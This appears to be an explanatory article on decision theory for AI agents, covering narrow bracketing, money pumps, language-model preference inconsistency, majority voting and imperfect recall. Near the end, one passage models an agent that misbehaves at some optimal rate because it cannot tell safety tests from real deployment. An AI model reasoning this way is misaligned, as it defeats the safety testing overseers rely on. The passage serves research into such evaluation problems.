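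Constant absolute risk aversion escapes because of a property of exponential functions. For a risk-averse agent, it corresponds to the utility function *u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*rx*), where a larger *r* means more caution. Adding *s* to every prize multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same positive number, *e*^(−*rs*), so the certainty equivalent rises by exactly *s* and the premium stays put. For two independent lotteries *X* and *Y*,

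E[*e*^(−*r*(*X* + *Y*))] = E[*e*^(−*rX*)] × E[*e*^(−*rY*)],

where E stands for the average over all outcomes. The agent can therefore choose the best *X* without knowing anything about *Y*. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair, such an agent takes A only if it values B at no more than $2.40. It must then value D at no more than −$7.60, so it prefers the sure loss of $7.50. Agents that ignore risk altogether escape too, because their premium is always zero.

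A developer could in principle use this exception to keep decisions consistent across separate fresh contexts, by having each one apply the same exponential formula. But the formula only works for independent bets. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that, with correlated gambles, a narrow bracketer can end up with a dominated combination unless it is risk-neutral. For example, if the agent with the coin tickets owns both the heads ticket and the tails ticket and judges each sale alone, it will sell each one for $46, receiving $92 for a pair certain to pay $100. A trader's positions often move together, so this exception offers limited protection.

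Bracketing only slightly doesn't help much either. Rabin and Weizsäcker also considered an agent that maximises a weighted average of a score for its total result and a score for the separate results. If the agent's valuation function is smooth and lacks constant absolute risk aversion, then for any positive weight on the separate results, however small, there is some pair of decisions in which the agent chooses a dominated combination. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the conflict with dominance to other ways of grouping decisions, again with the exception of constant absolute risk aversion. For example, an agent that considers Monday's trades together but separately from Tuesday's can still waste money across the two days.

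These results show that costly pairs exist. Rabin and Weizsäcker did not try to measure how often an agent will meet one.

### How often people make the mistake

In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, with hypothetical stakes of up to $1,000, 73% of participants chose A and D. When other participants saw the two combined lotteries side by side, they all chose B and C.

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the test with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They used the same small amounts as in the example above, but in pounds. A day before each session, they told participants they would receive £22 for attending, so that a loss would feel more like losing their own money. Each person saw one version.

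| Version | Participants | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, real payments | 53 | 28% |
| Two decisions, hypothetical payments | 44 | 34% |
| Two decisions, hypothetical payments 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
| One choice among the four combinations, real payments | 45 | 0% |

The drop from 28% to zero is the best evidence that presenting the decisions separately caused the mistake, since both groups could reach the same outcomes for the same stakes. Participants in the 28% group could see both decisions and were told that the results would be added together, so they had all the information they needed to judge the decisions together.

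A survey of the US public, with hypothetical payments, gave similar results. In the version with a $240 gain and a $750 loss, 66% chose the dominated pair, compared with 6% when the survey listed the combinations. People who correctly answered three math questions did only slightly better than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Narrow bracketing cannot explain the results for one pair of decisions in the survey. The first decision was between nothing and a gamble with equal chances of losing $500 or winning $600. The second was between losing $500 and a gamble with equal chances of losing $1,000 or losing nothing. Even when the combinations were listed, 29% of respondents chose the dominated one. Rabin and Weizsäcker call this puzzling and have no good explanation for it. A dominated choice is therefore not always a sign of narrow bracketing.

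Their statistical model attributed about 89% of the survey decisions to narrow bracketing, but it assumed that everyone had the same preferences. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, avoided this assumption. They split investment, sharing and shopping problems into parts whose results were added together, then checked whether any stable preferences could explain each person's choices under narrow or broad bracketing. Depending on the experiment, 40% to 43% of people were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0% to 16% with broad bracketing. After an adjustment for how much each model could explain by chance, narrow bracketing best described 74% of people.

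It is less clear how many people fall in between. *Too risky to hedge* (Zheng and Zhou, 2025) remarks that theorists have taken partial bracketing for granted. Ellis and Freeman classified only 5% of people this way in the 2020 draft of their study. But *Analyzing Individual Bracketing Behavior in Risk Aggregation Tasks* (De Giorgi, Omar and Post, 2026), which paid participants for choices between pairs of independent gambles, found partial bracketing in most of them. It varied so much with the gambles that De Giorgi and colleagues attribute it to inconsistent choice rather than to a rule for saving effort. The disagreement matters more for predicting what someone will do with a particular pair of gambles than for the theorem, which covers both full and partial bracketing.

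### When the balance is on the page and goes unused

Experiments on people give some reason to doubt that an agent will use its balance just because the prompt reports it. Ellis and Freeman recount that Kahneman and Tversky gave participants money before asking them to choose between lotteries. The amount made almost no difference to their choices, but their choices did change when the experimenters added the same money to the prizes.

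Fallucchi and Kaufmann found a similar effect with work. They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to decode sequences of letters, and asked how much extra pay they would need to decode 15 more. In two of the groups, everyone had to decode at least 15 sequences anyway:

- The "broad" group saw totals, such as 15 sequences for $6 or 30 sequences for $7.
- The "narrow" group saw only the additions, such as no extra sequences for an extra $4 or 15 extra for an extra $5. A notice at the top of the page gave the 15 required sequences and a $2 completion fee.

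Both groups were choosing between the same workloads and payments. In one scenario, the broad group wanted $2.88 on average for the additional work, and the narrow group wanted $2.07. A third group saw the same additions as the narrow group but had no required sequences. It wanted $2.31, which was not clearly different from the narrow group's figure. People seem to have priced the extra sequences as if they were the only ones, although bracketing broadly required only adding 15 and 15.

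Someone could exploit this gap through arbitrage, profiting from two prices for the same thing. Suppose one worker has both average prices and would pay as much to avoid the extra work as she would charge to do it. A contractor describes 15 more sequences as an addition to her workload and hires her to do them for $2.07. The contractor then describes her workload in totals and charges her $2.88 to reduce it from 30 sequences to 15. She is back to her original workload but has lost $0.81. This trade is only an illustration, because Fallucchi and Kaufmann measured the two prices in different people.

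The obvious precaution is to add the agent's balance and open positions to each option in its prompt, so that the model compares final outcomes directly. When there are several decisions at once, the software could list every combination, as Rabin and Weizsäcker did. This works for two decisions but soon becomes impractical, because ten decisions with two options each have 1,024 combinations.

### Why this is not a money pump

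Like the victim of a money pump, the worker ends up where she started with less money, but for a different reason. Her two prices differ because she ignores the required sequences under one description and counts them under the other. The three-trade pump works only on an agent with cyclic preferences. A narrow bracketer can rank every lottery by its certainty equivalent, and a ranking by sums of money cannot be cyclic.

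An agent can even satisfy all the axioms of expected utility within each decision and still choose a dominated combination. The agent that values prizes at √*x* maximises expected utility in both of its choices and wastes $19. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) attributes this kind of failure to how the agent combines the two risks. A narrow bracketer in the paper's model reduces each risk to its certainty equivalent before combining them, so its choices over the pair can violate Independence even when its choices over each risk satisfy it.

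An auditor could spot the three-trade pump from the record of trades alone. A narrow bracketer may finish the day with a profit but still earn less than it would have from a better combination of the available offers. To detect that loss, the auditor would also need a record of the offers it declined.

Showing an agent all its decisions together can prevent this kind of loss without changing its preference cycle. If the decisions arrive together and the prompt lists them all, the agent needs no memory to avoid the loss. If they arrive one at a time, it needs a record of its open positions and advance notice of later offers.

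### What is known about language models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given language models Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions both separately and as combined options, so it is still an open question whether models make this mistake when they can see both decisions. The available studies test parts of that question.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 questions from psychology to 12 models, all much older than current models. In one question, the model is given $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In a paired question, the model is given $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both questions offer the same final amounts, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second, as if the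 money they were given at the start did not count.

This was one of six preference questions, and another was about narrow framing, which is closely related to narrow bracketing. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the typical human answer to five of the six, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational. The study cannot show whether models bracket narrowly by default, because Bini and colleagues put related questions in one prompt and told the model to "treat each scenario as completely separate from the other".

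More recent models also respond to whether a prompt describes outcomes as gains or losses. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) found that six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording described losses rather than gains. The gap narrowed in every model when the models could first read two cards of further information, though a change in the prompt's format may explain part of this. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) suggests that models acquire such biases from human language, and that the way a scenario is described affects these biases.

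Such a shift is enough to produce dominated pairs when the model makes each decision in a fresh context. Suppose a model chooses A in 80% of calls and D in 70%. Because neither call can affect the other, it will choose both A and D in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. A researcher could put both decisions in one prompt and see whether the share falls below 56%. If the share stayed at 56%, the model would probably be judging each decision separately even when it could see both, and a longer memory alone would not correct the mistake.

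## Does repeated sampling reveal one stable set of preferences?

A model that chooses A in 80% of calls with the same prompt and B in the rest may have a single ranking of the options that chance sometimes hides. If so, a developer can recover the ranking by asking often enough. But if the answers don't come from any single ranking, a developer who takes more samples will only measure the inconsistency more precisely. This matters for agents that make each decision in a fresh context, because asking five times and taking the most common answer is an easy precaution that needs no memory.

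### How a model picks an answer

At each step of its reply, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. If *z*(*i*) is the score of token *i* and *τ* is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*(*i*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*(*j*)/*τ*)

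where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If A and B are the only possible answers, this becomes

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*(A) − *z*(B))/*τ*)).

If A's score is two points higher, the model picks A 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance that it picks the higher-scoring option approaches 100%.

Economists have long used the same formula, the logit choice rule, to describe people. It comes from random utility theory. In the version used here, a person has a fixed value for each option, adds a new random amount to each value at every choice, and takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that a model answering with a single token fits this description exactly:

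*U*(*i*) = *z*(*i*) + *τε*(*i*)

The scores act as the fixed values, the temperature sets the size of the noise, and each *ε* is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve.

The proof covers one prompt at a time. Within a prompt, the scores always form a ranking because they are numbers. But an option's score may change when another prompt lists it beside a different option, so a model can have a preference cycle across three prompts even though each choice follows the formula. The result also doesn't extend to a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because chance then affects every token of the reasoning as well as the answer.

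### What noise costs

Noise alone can cost an agent money. The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. A trader offers to swap the agent's item for another that it values equally, for a fee *f*. Without noise, the agent would refuse any fee. With noise, it accepts with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*f*/*s*))

where *s* is the noise scale in dollars. For a single-token choice, *s* is the temperature divided by the amount the model's score rises for each extra dollar of value.

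The trader earns *f* times this probability per offer, on average. The best fee is about 1.28*s*, because a lower fee brings in too little per swap and the agent accepts a higher one too rarely. At that fee, the agent accepts about 22% of offers and loses an average of about 0.28*s* per offer. If *s* is $1, a hundred offers cost it about $28. Since each swap leaves the agent with an item of equal value, the trader can keep swapping the two items back and forth. The agent loses money much as it would in the three-trade pump, even though its preferences contain no cycle.

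Suppose the software sends the prompt five times and accepts only if at least three replies are yes. If the errors are independent, the agent accepts about 7% of offers at the same fee and loses about 0.09*s* per offer. A trader who knew about the vote would cut the fee to about 0.65*s* and earn about 0.15*s* per offer, roughly half the original income.

The amount of noise varies widely between models. Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model's scores respond to the value of an investment. At a temperature of 1, their estimates imply that an advantage worth one percentage point of return raises the chance that Google's Gemma 4 31B chooses the better option from 50% to about 81%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model from Meta, the same advantage raises that chance only to about 51%.

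### Testing for a single ranking

If all of a model's inconsistency is noise around one ranking, its choice frequencies must follow a pattern. Suppose it picks A over B in 70% of calls and B over C in 80%. A's lead over C is then larger than either of the two smaller leads, so the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In general,

*p*(A over C) ≥ max(*p*(A over B), *p*(B over C))

whenever both probabilities on the right are at least one half. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. A model can violate it without having a cycle. If it picked A over C in 75% of calls, it would break the rule while still preferring A to C.

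Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the condition on seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more residents and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and every model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels. Chawla and colleagues then measured how far the frequencies fell short of the condition and simulated how large the shortfall would be if it came only from noise around one ranking.

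The shortfall was larger than noise could explain, even with the wording and order fixed. In the car dilemmas, the median excess ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B, averaged over sets of three items. For city populations, it ranged from 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B to 6.3 for OLMo 3 7B. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

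Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. The idea comes from voting theory, where a group of consistent voters can produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings in each call, with equal probability: A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B. It will then pick A over B in two-thirds of calls, and B over C and C over A equally often. In most of their comparisons, a statistical model with several rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a model with one. Some of the rankings seem to reflect confusion about facts. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

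This explanation is probably incomplete. For Gemma 4 31B, the statistical model found only one ranking in the car dilemmas, but the excess was still 3.3 points. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from noise that affects several items together.

Other evidence suggests more stability. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to the choices of seven models in each of four domains, including countries and policies. The rankings predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average and a minimum of 88.9%. This is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' findings, because a ranking can predict most winners correctly even when the frequencies break the pattern. High average accuracy is less reassuring in a market than in a survey, because a trader can look for the exceptions and offer only those choices.

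### Prices that don't add up

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested prices as well as rankings. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, to value flights, apartments and hotel rooms for a person whose wishes the prompt described. For some prompts, the models estimated the most this person would pay for one item. For others, they saw two priced offers and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $350 for another, they should be indifferent when the second is $50 cheaper.

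Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions, 15 times each, always in a new context. They then fitted a set of dollar values to the average answers. For flights and apartments, the typical remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed price, depending on the model. For hotels it was between 18.9% and 44.9%, although that test used only three kinds of room and some extreme combinations of price and quality.

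The clearest disagreements were between direct comparisons and separate valuations. The direct comparison differed from the gap between the separate valuations by more than sampling error in 42% of cases for Qwen 3.6 27B and 88% for Llama 3.3 70B, with the other models in between. In 2% to 12.5% of cases, the models clearly preferred one offer in the direct comparison and the other in the separate valuations.

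The analysis splits each answer into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best fit + persistent discrepancy + noise

More calls reduce the noise in the average but leave the discrepancy between separate valuations and direct comparisons unchanged. Suppose an agent holds flight B. It values flight A at $400 and B at $350 when asked about each separately, but values switching from B to A at $80 when asked to compare them. It could then pay up to $80 for a switch worth only $50 by its separate valuations.

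1. The trader offers to exchange B for A for $75. The agent accepts because the direct comparison puts the benefit at $80.
2. The trader offers $405 for A and asks $345 for B. The agent accepts both because of its separate valuations.

The agent has B again and is $15 poorer. It would lose the same amount if each valuation were averaged over a thousand calls.

The study does not show which kind of question comes closer to the person's real wishes. People also give different prices when the question changes, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Their test assumes that a person's wealth doesn't affect how much an item is worth to them, which is more plausible for a flight than for a year's rent.

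### Testing the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms of expected utility more directly:

- **Completeness:** They asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders, and counted a changed preference or a refusal to compare as a violation.
- **Transitivity:** They asked for all three comparisons among three options and looked for cycles.
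- **Continuity:** They raised the chance of the better prize in steps of five percentage points and checked that the model switched only once.
- **Independence:** They mixed both options with the same third lottery and checked that the preference stayed the same.

Models that reason before answering complied more often than models that answer immediately, across several model families and sizes. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other recent work. That work found widespread violations, but substantially fewer when models used more reasoning tokens.

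The Independence test is weaker than it sounds, because Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their monetary gain. In their published example, one option gives a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both otherwise pay $10. Someone with the usual Allais preferences would pass, since the first option is never worse. Success on such questions shows that a model can follow the instruction and compare the sums, but not that it would resist the Independence Money Pump when left to its own preferences.

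Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between portfolios without giving them a goal. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the models answered immediately with a single letter. All of them favoured portfolios with higher returns and lower risk, and their choices were transitive in 86% to 100% of the sets of three that could reveal a cycle. They did much worse when the prompt changed in ways that should not have mattered.

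| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Reversing the order of the options | Position decided none of the choices when one portfolio was clearly better, 14% when more return meant more risk, and 42% when the two were about equally attractive |
| Adding a third portfolio worse than both | On a scale where 1 means no change in the odds between the first two, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B |
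| Rewording the question as a compact table | Estimated risk aversion fell to about one-sixtieth of its original value for Llama 3.1 8B and barely changed for Gemma 4 31B |

In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that adding the useless third option had changed the odds by a factor of about 15. Under the condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding such an option would leave the odds unchanged. This condition is different from the Independence axiom, despite the similar name.

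Buchanan and Foster point out that position bias is harmless when two portfolios are identical, because the investor ends up with the same thing either way. The bias can cost the investor money if a trader attaches a fee to the option in the favoured position. They estimate that listing an option first affected Qwen 3 14B's choices about as much as two extra percentage points of return, on average. A trader who controlled the order could charge part of that as a fee.

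Reasoning did not reliably reduce the position effect. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before answering, the effect grew in three and reversed direction in the fourth. Tak and colleagues studied models with a built-in thinking mode, so both results may be right. Greater capability doesn't necessarily remove such effects. Among the older models that Bini and colleagues tested, larger and more advanced ones gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

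### What a majority vote repairs

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on whichever answer is more likely in a single call, whether or not it is correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives a formula in which voting helps greatly when the samples' errors are independent and not at all when they are perfectly correlated. As an example of independent errors, it cites a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues, in which voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

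Recent models often give the same answer each time, so taking a vote among their replies has little to correct. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one made no clear difference to the error for the worst-represented group. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a vote among three replies to the same prompt changed four models' accuracy on legal documents by less than half a percentage point. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found that voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score on one measure of checking mathematical work from 76% to 32%, and suggests that voting can make a wrong judgment more stable.

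A preference has no correct answer, so a vote can only find the model's most common choice for a particular prompt. The next table applies a five-sample vote to three hypothetical agents. The first is the noisy agent that pays 1.28*s* to swap equally valued items. The second chooses A in 80% of calls and D in 70%, in the pair of decisions that wastes ten cents. The third uses the three equally likely rankings described above and is offered the trades in the three-trade pump, with a fee too small to affect its choices.

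| Costly result | One sample per decision | Majority of five | Very many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the fee on an offer | 22% | 7% | Close to 0% |
| Chooses both A and D | 56% | 79% | Close to 100% |
| Makes all three trades and returns to A | 30% | 49% | Close to 100% |

Voting helps the first agent because its errors are independent and it refuses more often than it accepts. The other two have systematic tendencies, and voting makes them act on those tendencies more reliably. For a single-token choice, setting the temperature to zero has the same effect as voting with an unlimited number of samples. A developer who sets it to zero to make an agent consistent may turn an occasional cycle into a permanent one.

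Changing the prompt between samples can help with some systematic errors. For example, the software could present each swap in both orders and accept only if the model chooses the swap both times. This would require a second call, but it would block many trades that depend on the order of the options. It would not remove a preference cycle that appears in both orders, or make the model's separate valuations consistent with its direct comparisons.

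### From single choices to a series

These experiments measure how a model tends to respond to a single prompt. Buchanan and Foster isolated each query so that one prompt could not affect the next. Ford and colleagues did the same and cautioned that answers may differ once a model has a conversational history.

For an agent that starts every decision in a fresh context, such measurements are enough to predict a whole series. If *x*₁ is the first prompt, *a*₁ the choice that follows it, and so on, then

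*P*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃) = *P*(*a*₁ | *x*₁) × *P*(*a*₂ | *x*₂) × *P*(*a*₃ | *x*₃)

where the vertical bar means "given". Earlier trades matter only through what a later prompt reports. An agent that reads its full transcript has different probabilities from the second decision on:

*P*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃) = *P*(*a*₁ | *x*₁) × *P*(*a*₂ | *x*₁, *a*₁, *x*₂) × *P*(*a*₃ | *x*₁, *a*₁, *x*₂, *a*₂, *x*₃)

Experiments with isolated calls never sample the last two terms. In a fresh context, the noisy agent has a 22% chance of paying the next fee even if it has already paid nine times. If it could read about those nine payments, the chance might be higher or lower, but isolated calls can't show which, no matter how many are run. They also can't show whether a model that seems to use a different ranking in each call would keep one ranking throughout a conversation.

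## Which plans cannot be carried out without memory?

An agent that starts each decision in a fresh context cannot reliably refuse the first of two offers and accept the second if the offers look alike. In game theory, a decision problem has imperfect recall if the agent forgets something it once knew or did. Memory also matters when the decisions look different, because some plans depend on which options the agent has already turned down.

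### Forgetting a choice and forgetting having chosen

In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways to forget. A forgetful agent no longer knows something it observed or how it decided earlier. In their example, Bob submits heads or tails before a game and must confirm his choice on the day. He loses if the two differ, and he can't remember what he submitted. An absent-minded agent does not know whether it has made the decision at all. In their example of this, a coin starts heads up and Bob may turn it over. If he leaves it, he later sees heads again, cannot tell whether he has already had his turn, and decides a second time.

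Forgetful Bob has a separate rule for each decision. He can submit heads and then confirm heads without remembering anything, as long as he chooses both rules in advance. Absent-minded Bob has only one rule and uses it twice, with an independent random draw each time. A language model that receives the same prompt twice is in the same position as absent-minded Bob.

An agent that forgets its earlier choices struggles to be both unpredictable and consistent. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a footballer taking a penalty. The player picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking. The shot works only if the two choices match. A player who always picks left is easy to block, and one who tosses a coin for each choice will get a mismatch half the time. Tossing one coin and remembering the result would solve both problems.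 If two model calls had to coordinate like this, the software could make one random draw and include the result in both prompts.

AI agents often forget according to fixed rules, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. A developer may delete data to protect someone's privacy, or run many copies of an agent that can't see one another's records. Game theorists long treated imperfect recall as a curiosity because people don't forget according to fixed rules.

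### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. A driver's route has two exits that look identical, and on reaching one, the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. In the version that Fox and colleagues use, taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

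Let *q* be the probability that the driver continues at a junction. It has to be the same at both, since the driver can't tell them apart. The driver takes the second exit with probability *q*(1 − *q*) and passes both with probability *q*², so the plan is worth

4*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*² = 4*q* − 3*q*².

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6*q*, is zero at *q* = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1.

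A driver who could remember passing one junction would continue at the first, exit at the second and collect 4, which is 8/3 more than the 4/3 that a driver without memory can expect at best. The prompt could replace memory here. If the prompt for each junction included the distance travelled, the two prompts would differ and the model could follow the better plan in a fresh context.

Randomising helps here only because the driver forgets. As Tewolde and colleagues note, an agent with perfect recall and no opponent never does strictly better by randomising. If a developer set an absent-minded model's temperature to zero to make it consistent, the model would give the same answer at both junctions and could get a payoff of at most 1.

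### Why a good plan looks wrong on the road

Suppose the driver considers only plans without randomness and chooses the better one, "always continue". On reaching a junction, the driver thinks again. The plan passes both junctions, so this one is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now would pay

½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2,

while keeping to the plan would pay 1. Exiting looks better, but a driver who reasons this way will do so at the first junction and get 0.

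The driver's preferences have not changed, and the driver has learned nothing new, having known from the start that a junction would come. The lottery ticket holder, by contrast, reconsiders after seeing the die. The driver's mistake is to abandon the plan at this junction while assuming that they will still follow it at the other.

One solution is to choose *q* before setting out and never recalculate it. A developer can do this for a model by working out the best probability and having the software choose at random with that probability. The driver could also keep reasoning on the road, but would then have to assume how likely they are to be at each junction and what a choice at one implies about the choice at the other. Tewolde and colleagues study two combinations of these assumptions. In each, a plan is an equilibrium if the driver would not want to change it on reaching a junction.

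Under **causal decision theory**, the driver assumes that the present choice affects only the present junction. The theory is paired with generalized thirding, which weights each junction by how often the plan leads there. With *q* = 2/3, three trips produce on average three visits to the first junction and two to the second, so the driver assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second.

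| Choice now | If this is the first junction | If this is the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue, then follow the plan | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The two choices are equally good, so the driver has no reason to change the plan.

Under **evidential decision theory**, a driver choosing a probability now assumes that they have used and will use the same probability at every identical junction. The matching way to assign beliefs, generalized double halving, weights each complete trip by its probability and counts it once, however many junctions it includes. Every trip includes the first junction, so the expected value calculated on the road is again 4*q* − 3*q*², and *q* = 2/3 is still best.

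Combining the wrong pair leads the driver astray. If the driver used the evidential assumption but weighted trips by the number of junctions visited, the value to maximise would be

(8*q* − 6*q*²) / (1 + *q*),

which is highest at about *q* = 0.53. A driver who switched to that probability would earn about 1.28 per trip instead of 1.33.

The evidential assumption is almost literally true of repeated calls to a language model, because identical prompts produce identical probabilities. The causal assumption suits a single reply, because one unusual reply does not change the next.

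### Plans that are stable but poor

The best plan is always an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one. Neither statement holds in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues describe a road with three identical junctions where only the third exit has a prize, worth 6. "Always exit" earns nothing, but it is a causal equilibrium because a driver who continued once would expect to exit at the next junction and still earn nothing. An evidential driver rejects this plan because continuing with probability ½ at every junction would earn 6 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.75.

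An evidential equilibrium can be poor too. In another of their examples, an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Choosing right both times is worth 2, left both times is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth nothing. If the agent assumes at each choice that the other will be left, left is the best reply. Suppose a shopping agent buys a camera in one fresh context and a lens in another, and the two must be the same brand. The agent may choose the worse brand in each context because it expects to do so in the other. Naming the better brand in both prompts would fix this, and so would telling the agent in the second context which camera it bought.

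### How hard it is to find the best plan

With perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard with imperfect recall, so no fast method works for every case unless many famously difficult problems also have one. This is true even when every decision looks the same to the agent and no path through the tree has more than three steps.

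One proof turns a logic puzzle into a decision problem for an agent that forgets. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to find values that satisfy them all. In the decision problem, one clause is picked at random, and the agent gives a value for each of the clause's three variables in turn, seeing only which variable it is being asked about. It scores 1 if its answers satisfy the clause. It can be certain of scoring 1 only if one fixed set of answers satisfies every clause, so finding a perfect plan means solving the puzzle.

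Finding an equilibrium is probably easier. The 2023 paper shows that causal equilibria are exactly the points where no small change in the probabilities improves the payoff to a first approximation. It places the problem of finding an approximate one in the class CLS (continuous local search). The 2024 paper places the same problem for evidential equilibria in PLS, a class at least as hard, provided that the number of actions at each decision is fixed. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for finding either kind of equilibrium at high precision, but both problems are tractable at low precision, again with a fixed number of actions in the evidential case.

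These results describe the worst case. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first benchmark suite for decision problems with imperfect recall. It contains 61 problems, some with more than 20 million nodes. One group resembles the game Battleship, except that the player forgets every shot that missed. This represents a system that must delete what it learns about unsuitable candidates, such as people who cannot donate blood.

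They compared Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best plan, with faster methods that look for causal equilibria. Most runs had a four-hour limit.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it found the best payoff of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad, a variant of gradient descent | 98% | 61% |
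| Regret matching plus | 90% | 70% |

Regret matching keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the current mix of actions. It chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. The "plus" version resets negative totals to zero. Computer poker programs already relied on this family of methods, but few people had tried it on problems of this kind. The results slightly overstate how well AMSGrad performs, because Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 settings for it and reported the best, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune.

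Another group of problems concerns safety tests. In one example, a company may test an agent in simulation up to twice before deploying it, with a probability of 4/5 that it runs each test. The agent can't distinguish a test from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests. It gets nothing if it misbehaves in a test. Once deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If *g* is its probability of behaving well, its expected payoff is

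(0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²) × (10 − 9*g*),

where the first bracket is the chance that it reaches deployment. The best value of *g* is about 0.55, which earns 2.43. Always misbehaving earns 2 and is also a causal equilibrium, so a method that looks only for such equilibria could stop there. The company benefits from the agent's forgetting, because an agent that remembered passing two tests would know that the next occasion was real.

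### Preferential gaps

The driver needs memory to tell two identical situations apart. An agent may need memory even when every offer is different if it has a preferential gap, meaning that it has no preference between two options and still has none after a small improvement to either one.

Suppose an agent is looking for a flat. Flat A is close to work, flat B has a garden, and A− is flat A with a $20 fee. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B. If it were indifferent between A and B, as it might be between two identical $10 notes, it would prefer B to A− because of the fee. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) calls this the small improvement test and uses it to identify options that an agent cannot rank.

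Gaps in an agent's preferences can arise when it has several aims and no exact way to trade them off. Suppose flat A scores 10 for location and 0 for outdoor space, flat A− scores 9 and 0, and flat B scores 0 and 10. The agent gives location a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, gives outdoor space the rest, and prefers one flat to another only if its weighted total is higher at every weight in that range.

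| Weight on location | A | A− | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5.4 | 4 |

A beats A− at both weights, while B beats both at one weight and loses to both at the other. These preferences violate Completeness, one of the four axioms of expected utility theory.

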